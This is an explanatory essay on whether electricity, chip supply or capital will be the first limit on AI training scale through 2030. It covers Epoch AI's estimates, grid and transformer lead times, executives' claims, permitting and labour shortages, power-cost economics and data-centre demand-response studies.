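# Whether electricity will limit AI scaling before chips or capital

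## What it means for power, chips or money to be the bottleneck

AI scaling means making AI systems more capable by using more computation to train and run them. This computation happens in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth like that takes more chips, more electricity to run them, more money to pay for both, and more data to train on. At some point one of these will run short before the others. Many people expect it to be electricity, particularly in the United States, where total supply barely grew for decades. Others expect it to be advanced chips, which only a handful of factories make, or money, which investors would have to keep providing.

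### From electricity to computation

A data center takes electricity from the grid or its own generators, lowers the voltage and feeds the power to racks of servers. AI chips in the servers do the arithmetic, while ordinary processors, memory and network switches supply them with data. Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, so the site uses more power for pumps, chillers and fans to remove it. The site's total draw is its facility power, and the part that reaches servers and networking is its IT power. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The AI chips get only about 40% of the site's power, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

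Five quantities then determine how much training a site can do:

**training FLOP = facility power × chips per watt × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × time**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and people measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. "Chips per watt" is a small fraction that already accounts for the power used by cooling and other overhead. Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips sit idle for part of the run while data arrives from memory and from other chips.

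Take a site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of facility power, roughly what a million US homes use. The usual unit of AI hardware is the Nvidia H100, a chip that Nvidia rates at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that rating by 1.82 for the rest of the server and the network, and then by the ratio of total power to IT power. At an efficient site, with a ratio near 1.1, the result is about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. From there:

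- 1 GW divided by 1.4 kilowatts is about 714,000 H100s.
- At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, their combined top speed is about 7×10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- At 35% utilization, the run achieves 2.5×10²⁰.
- Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 2×10²⁷ FLOP.

This is some four times the size of the largest training run publicly known, which produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

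Because the factors multiply, an error in any of them carries through to the answer, and two of them, power per chip and chip speed, are less settled than they look. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana (1.1 GW and the computing speed of 700,000 H100s) imply about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's whole fleet, which has more of the newer chips, averages about 1.1 kilowatts. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes 8-bit training as the norm for most frontier runs. If the gigawatt site trained in 8-bit at the same utilization, it would reach about 4×10²⁷ operations.

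### When a constraint binds

The formula takes the power as given and assumes that the chips are there. In practice each input sets its own ceiling on the size of a run, and the largest feasible run is the lowest of those ceilings:

**largest run = the smallest of (power ceiling, chip ceiling, money ceiling, data ceiling)**

The input with the lowest ceiling is the binding constraint. More of anything else adds nothing until someone relieves it.

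Suppose the owner of the gigawatt site has received only 500,000 chips. Another 100 megawatts would add nothing to output, while another 100,000 chips would raise it by a fifth. If the owner instead receives 900,000 chips, the site can't power about 186,000 of them, so more power would raise output. Economists call the value of one more watt to the owner the shadow price of power, which is zero in the first case and positive in the second.

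Money fits this scheme awkwardly because it also buys power and chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a large AI data center at around $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, most of it for chips and other IT equipment. A developer with $15 billion can therefore build and equip only about half a gigawatt, even if the local utility offers more. But a developer with more money can also get more power by paying for gas turbines, or more chips by paying suppliers to expand. So "power is the bottleneck" has to mean something like "power runs out before chips or money at the prices and dates developers face."

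### Dearer, later or unavailable

People use the phrase "power bottleneck" for three rather different situations.

People who call power the bottleneck sometimes mean that electricity costs more. Higher prices alone do little to limit computation. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and colleagues point out that chips in a current frontier data center cost roughly ten times as much as the power, so even if electricity prices tripled, power would still cost much less than the chips. Expensive electricity reduces profits, and if it stops a project, the project was already short of money.

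People who call power the bottleneck sometimes mean that electricity arrives later than chips or money. The relevant measure is time to power, the wait between deciding to build and getting usable electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes companies taking their training data centers to new regions to shorten the wait. Epoch AI expects power problems to add "months — but not years" to construction.

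If a developer's computing would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year and every site opens six months late, then on any given date the developer has about 63% of the computing it planned. Its computing still grows 2.5-fold a year, because a constant delay doesn't change the growth rate. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting longer, so late openings alone do not show that scaling is ending.

The strongest claim is that a company cannot get the power it needs at any price, which makes sense only for a specific place and date. A rich company can build power plants and transmission lines almost anywhere that allows them if it has ten years. But money may not be enough to get power in a crowded district like Northern Virginia by next summer. A data center also can't simply outbid other customers, because state commissions oversee what US utilities charge.

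### Whose shortage, and a shortage of what

One company can be short of computing when others are not. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had built in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal eased Anthropic's shortage without adding to the world's electricity generation or its total supply of computing.

Chips can be flown wherever export controls allow, but electricity mostly stays on the grid that produced it. A power shortage can therefore limit some countries and not others, whereas a chip shortage affects the whole world. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 GW of demand equals about 5% of the power generated in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. If American sites ran out of power, some of the chips meant for them could go abroad,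 so world computing would fall by less than American computing.

The energy generated over a year is different from the capacity available at a particular place and hour. US power plants generated about 4,178 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 477 GW, from roughly 1,200 GW of installed capacity. Much of the unused capacity is solar panels at night and wind turbines in still air, and grid operators need much of the rest on the hottest afternoons of the year. Even so, the grid has power to spare in most hours. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to the data centers.

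Confusing energy use with power capacity makes compatible figures seem to conflict. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers' electricity consumption rose 17% that year, while *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI data centers' power requirements are roughly doubling every year. The first figure is the energy used by all data centers, including those that store email and stream films, whereas the second is the capacity needed for AI. AI sites also draw less than their capacity most of the time, and Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60–80% of it.

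### The present scale

At the end of 2025 the world had about 30 GW of AI data center capacity, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this from chip sales. It took the rated power of every AI chip that the major manufacturers had sold and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. Actual consumption was lower, because the estimate assumes that all those chips run at full power at once, and some were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents and the number in operation at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long installation takes.

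The most common figure for 2030 is 100 GW for AI in the United States alone. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave a range of 30 to 80 GW and introduced 100 GW as an aggressive assumption, but later in the same article they called about 100 GW their best projection. By July 2026, Ostrovsky was presenting it as the level US demand could reach if the current trend lasted through the decade. The figure is therefore an extrapolation, not a total of sites under construction. For comparison, all of US industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, 100 GW of data centers would cost around $3 trillion, which is one reason some people think money will run out before power.

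### Epoch AI's four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI published the most influential side-by-side comparison of the limits in August 2024. Training runs were then growing about fourfold a year, and the largest had reached roughly 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of the same growth would lead to a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. To assess whether physical limits would prevent this, Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

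| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW for one developer, spread over several US sites |
| Chip manufacturing | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent in images and video) |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² | Delays that accumulate as data passes through a model's layers in sequence |

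Epoch AI's power estimate started with the capacity of all US data centers, about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that one developer could put 10% to 40% of this supply into a single training run, and it used the same range for chips. Its central figure was 26%, which assumes that the best-equipped company would hold a third of the total and devote 80% of its share to training. That gave about 8 GW.

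A 2030 training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. Epoch AI based this estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and longer training by three. With 8 GW available, the run would leave a margin of only about 2 GW.

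Chip supply was a looser constraint. The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP, though this depended on how fast suppliers could expand production of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. The estimates for data spanned more than three orders of magnitude because nobody knew how much images and video would help a model to reason, so they gave little indication of whether data would limit scaling. Latency would become a constraint only at much larger scales.

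Epoch AI concluded that 2×10²⁹ was feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first limit and chips the second. That order is uncertain because the two ranges overlap from 1×10²⁹ to 2×10³⁰. Epoch AI also thought power might be easier to expand than chips, since the energy industry is less concentrated and had added capacity on the scale of 100 GW before. Money was not one of the four ceilings, and Epoch AI mostly did not address whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

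Several of the inputs have changed since then, the power supply most of all. Epoch AI expected American AI to have 30 GW in 2030, which is about what AI had worldwide by the end of 2025, and the American projection has since more than tripled. In 2024 Epoch AI deliberately assumed that supply would not outgrow the forecasts of utilities and independent analysts, but developers have since started generating their own power, usually from natural gas. Projected demand for power has risen too, even though chips are improving somewhat faster than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later projected that the largest single training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

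The chip forecast has held up well. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30–100% a year and new chips to get 44% faster each year, so the total computing power sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. In October 2026, it estimated that the total had actually grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The assumption about one developer's share looks weaker. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, and that covered research, training and serving its users. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs take up less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three companies with published estimates, including OpenAI. A run might use a larger share while it lasts, but even half of OpenAI's computing would have been only 5–7.5% of the world's total, which is below the range Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take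 a growing share over the next few years, which would make the old assumption more accurate.

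## The case that electricity binds first

In 2024, Epoch AI ranked power as a slightly tighter constraint than chips. CSIS holds this view with far fewer reservations. It calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing and treats access to advanced chips as a secondary concern, because the largest data center companies already have chips they can't power. In CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, Maryam Khan Cope argues that power supply has replaced silicon as the limit on how fast anyone can deploy new AI computing.

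### Fast data halls, slow grids

The argument is mainly about speed. A developer can build a gigawatt-scale data center in up to two years, according to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), and Nvidia wants to make the last stage much shorter. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck announced prefabricated modules that could be running 14 days after delivery, compared with about six months for conventional construction (陈, 2026, *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心”*).

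Grid equipment takes longer to deliver, so buyers have to forecast demand further ahead. Suppose AI's need for power doubles every year, as it has been doing, and a large transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive. A utility ordering today has to plan for about 5.5 times its present AI load. If it assumes growth of 50% a year, already extraordinary for an American utility, it will order enough for 2.7 times the present load, about half of what its customers will want. When it notices the shortfall and orders more, the new equipment will take another two and a half years to arrive.

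A grid with plenty of spare capacity could absorb such errors, but CSIS argues that the American grid has almost none. US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, but planners count only the share of each plant's capacity that is likely to be available when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84% of a coal plant's, 78% of a gas plant's, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Replacing coal with solar can therefore increase total capacity while reducing what is available at the peak. When CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, it found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

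On this accounting, a gigawatt of new demand takes about 1.3 GW of new gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels. CSIS calls the adjustment rough, since other grids use different percentages. The adjustment also assumes that data centers draw full power during peak demand.

### From the power plant to the server

Power from a new plant reaches a data center through a chain of equipment, and each piece has its own queue. A step-up transformer at the plant raises the voltage so that less power is lost on the way. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation, where another transformer lowers the voltage, and circuit breakers cut off any part that develops a fault. Even small components can cause delays. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Sonal Patel, 2026) reported two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings through which a conductor enters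 a transformer's steel tank.

Articles from 2026 often give the average wait for a large transformer as 128 weeks, a figure that the trade magazine POWER traces to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025. In May 2026, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put waits for large units at up to four years. The normal wait before the pandemic was 12 to 16 weeks, according to 龙 in *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈*, a Chinese account of a Morgan Stanley research note. The smaller transformers that serve neighborhoods have become easier to get.

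| Link in the chain | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plant | Until 2030 or later for equipment ordered in 2025 | CSIS |
| Connecting a power plant to the grid | 4 to 6 years | Anthropic |
| New transmission line | More than 10 years on average | Anthropic |
| Step-up transformer | 144 weeks on average | POWER |
| Substation transformer | 128 weeks on average, up to 4 years for the largest | POWER, pv magazine |
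| Circuit breakers | About 3 years from US makers | Anthropic |
| Power for a data center in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | CSIS |
| The data center itself | Up to 2 years | Anthropic |

Many of these waits overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. Developers can also order equipment early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the Microsoft contract they will serve. But when factories can't make enough for everyone, ordering early helps only the buyers who do it. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025.

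Electrical transformers, though, do not obviously take longer to get than chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Jensen Huang* that adding chip manufacturing capacity is a "2-3 year problem," which is about as long as the average transformer takes. The difference in lead time is much clearer for transmission lines and grid connections.

### The forecasts

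Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He extrapolated the growth of the largest training cluster from about 1 GW in 2026 to 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. He thought power would probably be the tightest constraint on supply, but that American natural gas could provide all the power needed if the government removed the obstacles. He went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI's growth.

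In January 2025 the research organization RAND projected from the growth of chip production that AI could need 117 GW worldwide by 2028. Anthropic drew on this and other forecasts when it estimated in July 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by then. It also estimated demand from the size of individual training runs. Anthropic expected to use a 5 GW data center for a single run in 2028, so a handful of competing companies would need 20 to 25 GW for frontier training, and about as much again or more to run the finished models. Anthropic buys huge amounts of computing and was asking the government for faster permits and access to federal land, so it had reason to stress the need. It maintained that the United States could meet the demand.

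So far these forecasts look reasonable. The largest sites did reach about 1 GW in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the world to add 43 GW of AI capacity in 2027, more than the total in October 2026, and another 40 GW in 2028. Added to the existing 30 to 43 GW, this would bring the total to between 113 and 126 GW, close to RAND's figure.

But this is poor evidence for a power shortage. RAND was projecting how much power AI would need if chip production kept growing. If actual capacity keeps up with that projection, data centers are getting the power they need.

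### What the executives say

More direct testimony comes from people who buy and sell the chips. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast that his problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of "warm shells," meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. He could end up with chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. This is the best-known statement of the view that power is the first limit, and Microsoft doesn't sell chips to other data center owners on anything like Nvidia's scale. But the claim also suited Nadella, since a lack of sites is a more comfortable explanation for slower cloud growth than a lack of customers.

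Huang made similar statements through 2026. He told Dwarkesh Patel that energy, unlike chip capacity, takes "a long time" to add. In another BG2 interview in October, he predicted that land, power, buildings and construction labor would be the biggest bottleneck of 2027, according to *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (砺石, 2026). Clark Tang, one of the interviewers, cited a market estimate that customers had announced demand for about 50 GW of chips but would have land, power and buildings for only 35 to 40 GW, a shortfall of 20–30%.

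Huang is well placed to know. He said in September that Nvidia tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. He also has a lot to gain from a power shortage. He argues that it raises Nvidia's market share because customers then choose the chips that produce the most per watt, which he says are Nvidia's. *Nvidia invests up to US$3B in Lancium* (Hess, 2026) reported that Nvidia was also preparing to invest at least $2 billion in Lancium, which develops energy infrastructure for data centers.

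In the October interview, Nvidia's CEO said that substrates (the bases on which chips are mounted) and optical parts were scarce as well as power, and that customers were getting far less than they wanted. In February he predicted that investment in supply would eventually bring energy costs down, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Build-Out Will Eventually Lower Energy Costs* (2026).

Hock Tan runs Broadcom, which develops custom AI chips with Google and OpenAI. In September 2026 he told analysts that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips than it was forecasting but that he wondered whether customers would deploy them on time, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He mentioned delays in building data center shells. He also mentioned the memory shortage and said he would raise the forecast if Broadcom could secure more supply. Some analysts thought the forecast was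 low, and blaming customers' construction delays let Tan defend it without admitting to weak demand.

All three men were talking about finished sites at least as much as about electricity. A shortage of electricians can leave a data hall empty even when the local substation has spare power. Their remarks support the claim that chips can arrive before there is anywhere to put them, but they are weaker evidence that the country lacks generating capacity.

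### What money can't hurry

Developers will pay much more for electricity to get it sooner. xAI rented gas generators on trailers for its Memphis site because the grid connection would have taken too long, even though the generators cost much more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. People who think electricity binds first reply that developers can't avoid some delays by spending more.

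Permits are the clearest example. Anthropic counts six main types, covering land use and environmental effects at the federal, state and local levels. The data center, the power plant and the transmission line each need their own permits, and developers need most of them before construction starts. Allowing two years for construction, Anthropic calculated that a gigawatt-scale site would need its preconstruction approvals by 2026 to operate in 2028. A project still waiting for those approvals in December 2026 will probably not be operating in 2028.

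Lawsuits can delay the process further. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explained the problem to McKenzie in *The AI energy bottleneck, with Tim Fist*. Federal law requires agencies to follow a proper procedure when they review a project's environmental effects, and opponents can sue over the procedure even after the strictest review. A long line crosses many jurisdictions, and people in each may object. Litigation repeatedly held up Fist's example, the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line between Iowa and Wisconsin, which was meant to connect some 160 clean energy projects. The United States built about 4,000 miles of new transmission line in 2013, but Fist put the pace at around 500 miles a year by the time of the interview.

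Skilled workers are also scarce. Huang named plumbers and electricians as the hardest bottleneck, and Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, warned that shortages of skilled labor could slow construction despite billions in funding. The United States may be short about 300,000 electricians over the next decade, 龙 reports, and more than a fifth of the current workforce is 55 or older. Higher wages can draw electricians from other building work, but new electricians usually need a four- or five-year apprenticeship. Nvidia and a branch of the electricians' union plan to train about 6,000 qualified electricians for data center work in a pilot's first year, but this won't increase the total number of electricians.

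Factories will also be a constraint for a few years. Transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019, yet buyers still wait. One reason is that a single American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel used in transformer cores (赵, *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*). The United States imports about 80% of its large transformers. Manufacturers are putting nearly $2 billion into new North American capacity, but much of it won't open until around 2028. After that the shortage may ease. Wood Mackenzie expects annual US sales of power equipment for data centers to grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*), and higher prices are unlikely to account for all of that growth.

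Local consent may be the hardest thing to obtain. By July 2026, public opposition to data centers was growing across the United States (Lee, 2026, *'Don't panic about Kimi K3'*). People object to higher electricity bills and the use of scarce water, among other things. In June, 14 state legislatures were considering some form of moratorium, and New York had a draft bill to pause new projects. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott asked regulators to ensure that data centers didn't raise other customers' costs. More projects were losing local votes and approvals.

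A moratorium bill doesn't block any data centers while it is under consideration, and a developer turned away by one state can try another. A moratorium's effect also depends on the state. CSIS expects nine states to hold 70% of American data center capacity in 2030, with 34% in Virginia and Texas combined. The Northeast has attracted little development, so a pause in New York would affect the industry far less than one in Virginia.

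### What would have to be true

Electricity can be the binding constraint through 2030 only if the delays last years and keep growing, since a constant delay leaves the growth rate unchanged. The waits for transmission lines fit this pattern well, but the waits for transformers fit it less well if the new factories open on schedule.

The argument also requires that workarounds for grid delays supply only a small share of new demand. CSIS itself describes companies building gas plants beside their data centers, some with no grid connection, and moving training to states where they can get power sooner. Anthropic notes that on-site generators can let a data center start at partial capacity before all its grid connections are ready. If such measures can supply most of the new demand, a seven-year queue in Northern Virginia is weak evidence of a limit on the total power available for AI.

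Finally, the power-first view requires that chips go unused for lack of power. Several million of the chips sold by early 2026 were not yet running, but ordinary installation time could explain that. The idle stock would have to grow faster than sales, with electricity as the reason. Even then, it might never get very large. Huang says Nvidia now sells over $40 billion of equipment per gigawatt, so the 10 to 15 GW gap that Tang described would mean $400 billion to $600 billion of idle hardware if Nvidia supplied all of it. Few buyers would take delivery of hardware they couldn't run. They would probably postpone their orders first, and a power shortage would then look like weak demand for chips.

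## The case that electricity can be bought in time

The opposing view also starts from idle hardware. A gigawatt of AI chips costs tens of billions of dollars, so their owner will pay far more than the usual price for electricity rather than leave them idle. In the fullest version of this argument, published in December 2025, Epoch AI argued that American power supply stagnated because nobody needed more, that AI developers can afford to pay for speed, and that several sources together could cover the 100 GW American AI might need by 2030. Shortages would then delay data centers by months rather than years.

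### Why American supply stood still

Epoch AI attributes the lack of growth in US generating capacity to flat demand, while CSIS sees it as a sign that the grid has no slack. If Americans had wanted more electricity than power companies could supply, the price would have risen, but after inflation it has barely moved in twenty years. If Epoch is right, the lack of growth is weak evidence of how fast the country could build if it had to.

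Another 100 GW would be about 10% of US peak capacity. Adding it over four or five years would require growth of 2–3% a year, a rate the United States last reached in the 1980s.

Flat prices are good evidence about the past, but they don't show that the country can still build quickly. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study that supplies one of Epoch AI's largest figures, warns that comparisons with the growth of the 1950s to 1970s understate today's difficulties. Permitting rules are now stricter, and land and skilled workers are scarcer.

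Wholesale electricity in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in early 2026 than a year before. Ostrovsky cites a market monitor who attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centers, though some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. But by Epoch AI's own reasoning, prices should rise if demand is starting to exceed supply.

### What a month of computing is worth

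At $80 per megawatt-hour, a site drawing 1 GW all year spends about $0.7 billion on electricity. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that a company renting out AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. From there:

- Tripling the price of power adds $1.4 billion a year.
- Opening one month late forgoes $0.8 billion to $1 billion in rent.
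- A year of triple-price power therefore costs about as much as six or seven weeks of delay.

Even five years at the triple price would add $7 billion, equal to only seven or eight months of rent, so a developer who would otherwise wait two years for a grid connection should pay it.

Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. Epoch AI modeled a typical American data center with 1 GW of IT power and put its total cost at $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their lifetimes. The model's electricity price and usage imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says that if the price of power doubled, an hour on one of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) would cost $1.50 instead of $1.40. This looks right, since an H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts uses 11 cents of electricity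 an hour at $80 per megawatt-hour.

How much a developer should pay for power depends on whether it already owns the chips. If it does, the money for them is already spent, and running them is better than leaving them idle as long as power costs less than the rent they earn. The break-even power price is around $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour, about 14 to 17 times the normal price. A developer still deciding whether to build also has to recover the $8.5 billion annual cost, which leaves $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion of the annual rent. Permanently tripling the power price would take $1.4 billion of that, nearly all of the low estimate. The claim that buyers will pay whatever it takes is therefore much stronger for a finished site with chips installed than for a planned one.

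Recent rents leave more room to pay extra for electricity. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) lists contracts worth $9.7 million to $25 million a year per megawatt. It compares on-site gas engines at $125 per megawatt-hour with grid power at $66 and estimates that the difference equals 2–6% of revenue.

Companies that sell access to their own models can earn even more. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put the revenue at up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for a $5 billion power plant in about 20 days. But that figure applies only to chips used entirely to serve paying customers. Developers also use much of their computing for research, and over 90% of American AI users are on free chatbots.

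### The sum against 100 GW

Epoch AI then asked where 100 GW might come from. Like CSIS, it discounted gas and solar plants for their reliability at peak demand.

| Source | Potential by 2030 | After discount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 100 GW | 80 GW | Some plants are out of service at the peak |
| Solar | 200 GW, at 40 GW a year | 40 GW | No output at night |
| Demand response | 76 to 126 GW | No discount | Data centers cut their draw at the peak |
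| Batteries | 100 GW | No separate figure | They store power and run down within hours |
| Geothermal | Hundreds of megawatts by 2028 | Very little | Perhaps 40 GW, but only by 2035 |
| Off-grid solar with gas backup | Over 1,000 GW in the Southwest | No figure | Speculative, and needs a lot of land |

Epoch AI gave no grand total, but with the lower figure for demand response, the discounted estimates add up to 196 GW, nearly twice the target.

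The gas figure is based on manufacturers' production plans. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine manufacturers, expect to produce more than 200 GW between them by 2030, and Mitsubishi and smaller firms will add to that. But these companies sell worldwide, and American customers provide only 20–40% of their revenue. At that share, 40 to 80 GW of the 200 GW would go to the United States, and not all of it to AI. Epoch AI responds that AI companies can buy other customers' places in the queue. AI companies already accounted for 65% of Siemens's most recent orders.

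Epoch AI's discount for solar may be too small. It divides solar capacity by five, which counts 200 GW of panels as 40 GW. At the 13% that PJM credits to solar farms, the same panels would count as only 26 GW. The credit also tends to fall as more panels are built, because they all stop producing at the same time of day.

### Power from cutting demand

Demand response involves no new power plants. The Duke researchers examined 22 grid areas that serve 95% of US peak demand and found that average demand was 53% of the peak. A data center that cuts its use of grid power when demand is highest could use some of the spare capacity the rest of the time.

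To estimate how much, they took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and treated each area's highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most its grid could serve. They then added a constant block of new demand to every hour and cut it back whenever the total went over the limit. The share of energy that the new customers lose is:

**curtailment rate = yearly sum of max(0, existing demand + new load − seasonal peak) ÷ (8,760 hours × new load)**

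Suppose a grid's record peak is 100 GW and data centers add 10 GW. When everyone else is using 85 GW, the data centers run at full power. At 94 GW they have to give up 4 GW, and at 100 GW they have to leave the grid altogether.

Norris and colleagues increased the block in each area until the average curtailment rate over the nine years reached a chosen level. Together, the 22 areas could take 76 GW at a rate of 0.25%, 98 GW at 0.5%, and 126 GW at 1%.

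A curtailment rate of 0.25% is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, but most of the cuts would be partial. Data centers would reduce their power use by roughly a quarter on average over about 85 hours, and in 73 of those hours they would keep at least half their power. The energy lost is worth less than a day's rent, so in theory this is by far the cheapest way to get connected early.

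Cuts of a quarter are also about what data centers can manage. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a very large site can cut its power use by about that much for several hours by delaying jobs and slowing down its chips. Field trials have achieved cuts of 10–40%.

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, repeated Duke's analysis with a model of 16 US regions that schedules power plants, batteries and transmission between regions hour by hour. Their annual totals were close to Duke's, and 50 GW of new demand lost less than 0.1% of its energy. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the new data centers had to cut their draw by more than 90% in at least one hour. A site can do this only by shutting down or by running almost entirely on its own generators and batteries.

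Location makes things worse. The model would place less than 4 GW in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but companies have announced sites that would add about 13 GW to that region. With no new power plants, those data centers would face power cuts in more than 550 hours a year. An industry alliance whose members include Google and Nvidia says flexible data centers could add roughly 100 GW to the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues estimate about half that in their idealized cases, and they consider their estimates upper bounds.

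The Duke researchers acknowledged several omissions. They didn't model transmission, so a data center could avoid pushing regional demand above its peak and still overload a local power line. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* mistakenly describes the 76 GW as spare transmission capacity. The researchers also ignored the time that power plants take to start up and change their output. But their estimate could be too low, because they didn't count the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond what the record peak requires.

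They also did not assume that anyone had agreed to the cuts. Data centers have rarely joined demand response programs, because they promise their customers uninterrupted service and the programs pay little. Many data centers also house several tenants, who would have to agree on how to share the cuts and the payments.

The rules are starting to change. Texas now requires large new users to install remote disconnection equipment and use less power during grid emergencies. In June 2026 federal regulators ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their terms for large customers and to develop services for flexible ones. PJM had earlier proposed letting data centers avoid certain charges by volunteering for power cuts, and imposing the cuts if too few volunteered. Data center companies objected that nobody else faced such a requirement.

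### How much of the supply is real

A developer can pay to move up the queue for a turbine, but this does little to change how many turbines factories deliver next year. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027, because too few are far enough along in construction. They expect reliable capacity from all sources to grow by about 15 GW a year, rising to more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade. All new customers will have to share these additions, and the authors expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027.

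Money has more effect over several years. The three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 GW for $100 billion over five years, according to Dwarkesh Podcast. If AI companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' capital spending at the current rate. But the manufacturers may want the money up front, because they expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that never came, and the unused factories nearly bankrupted some of them.

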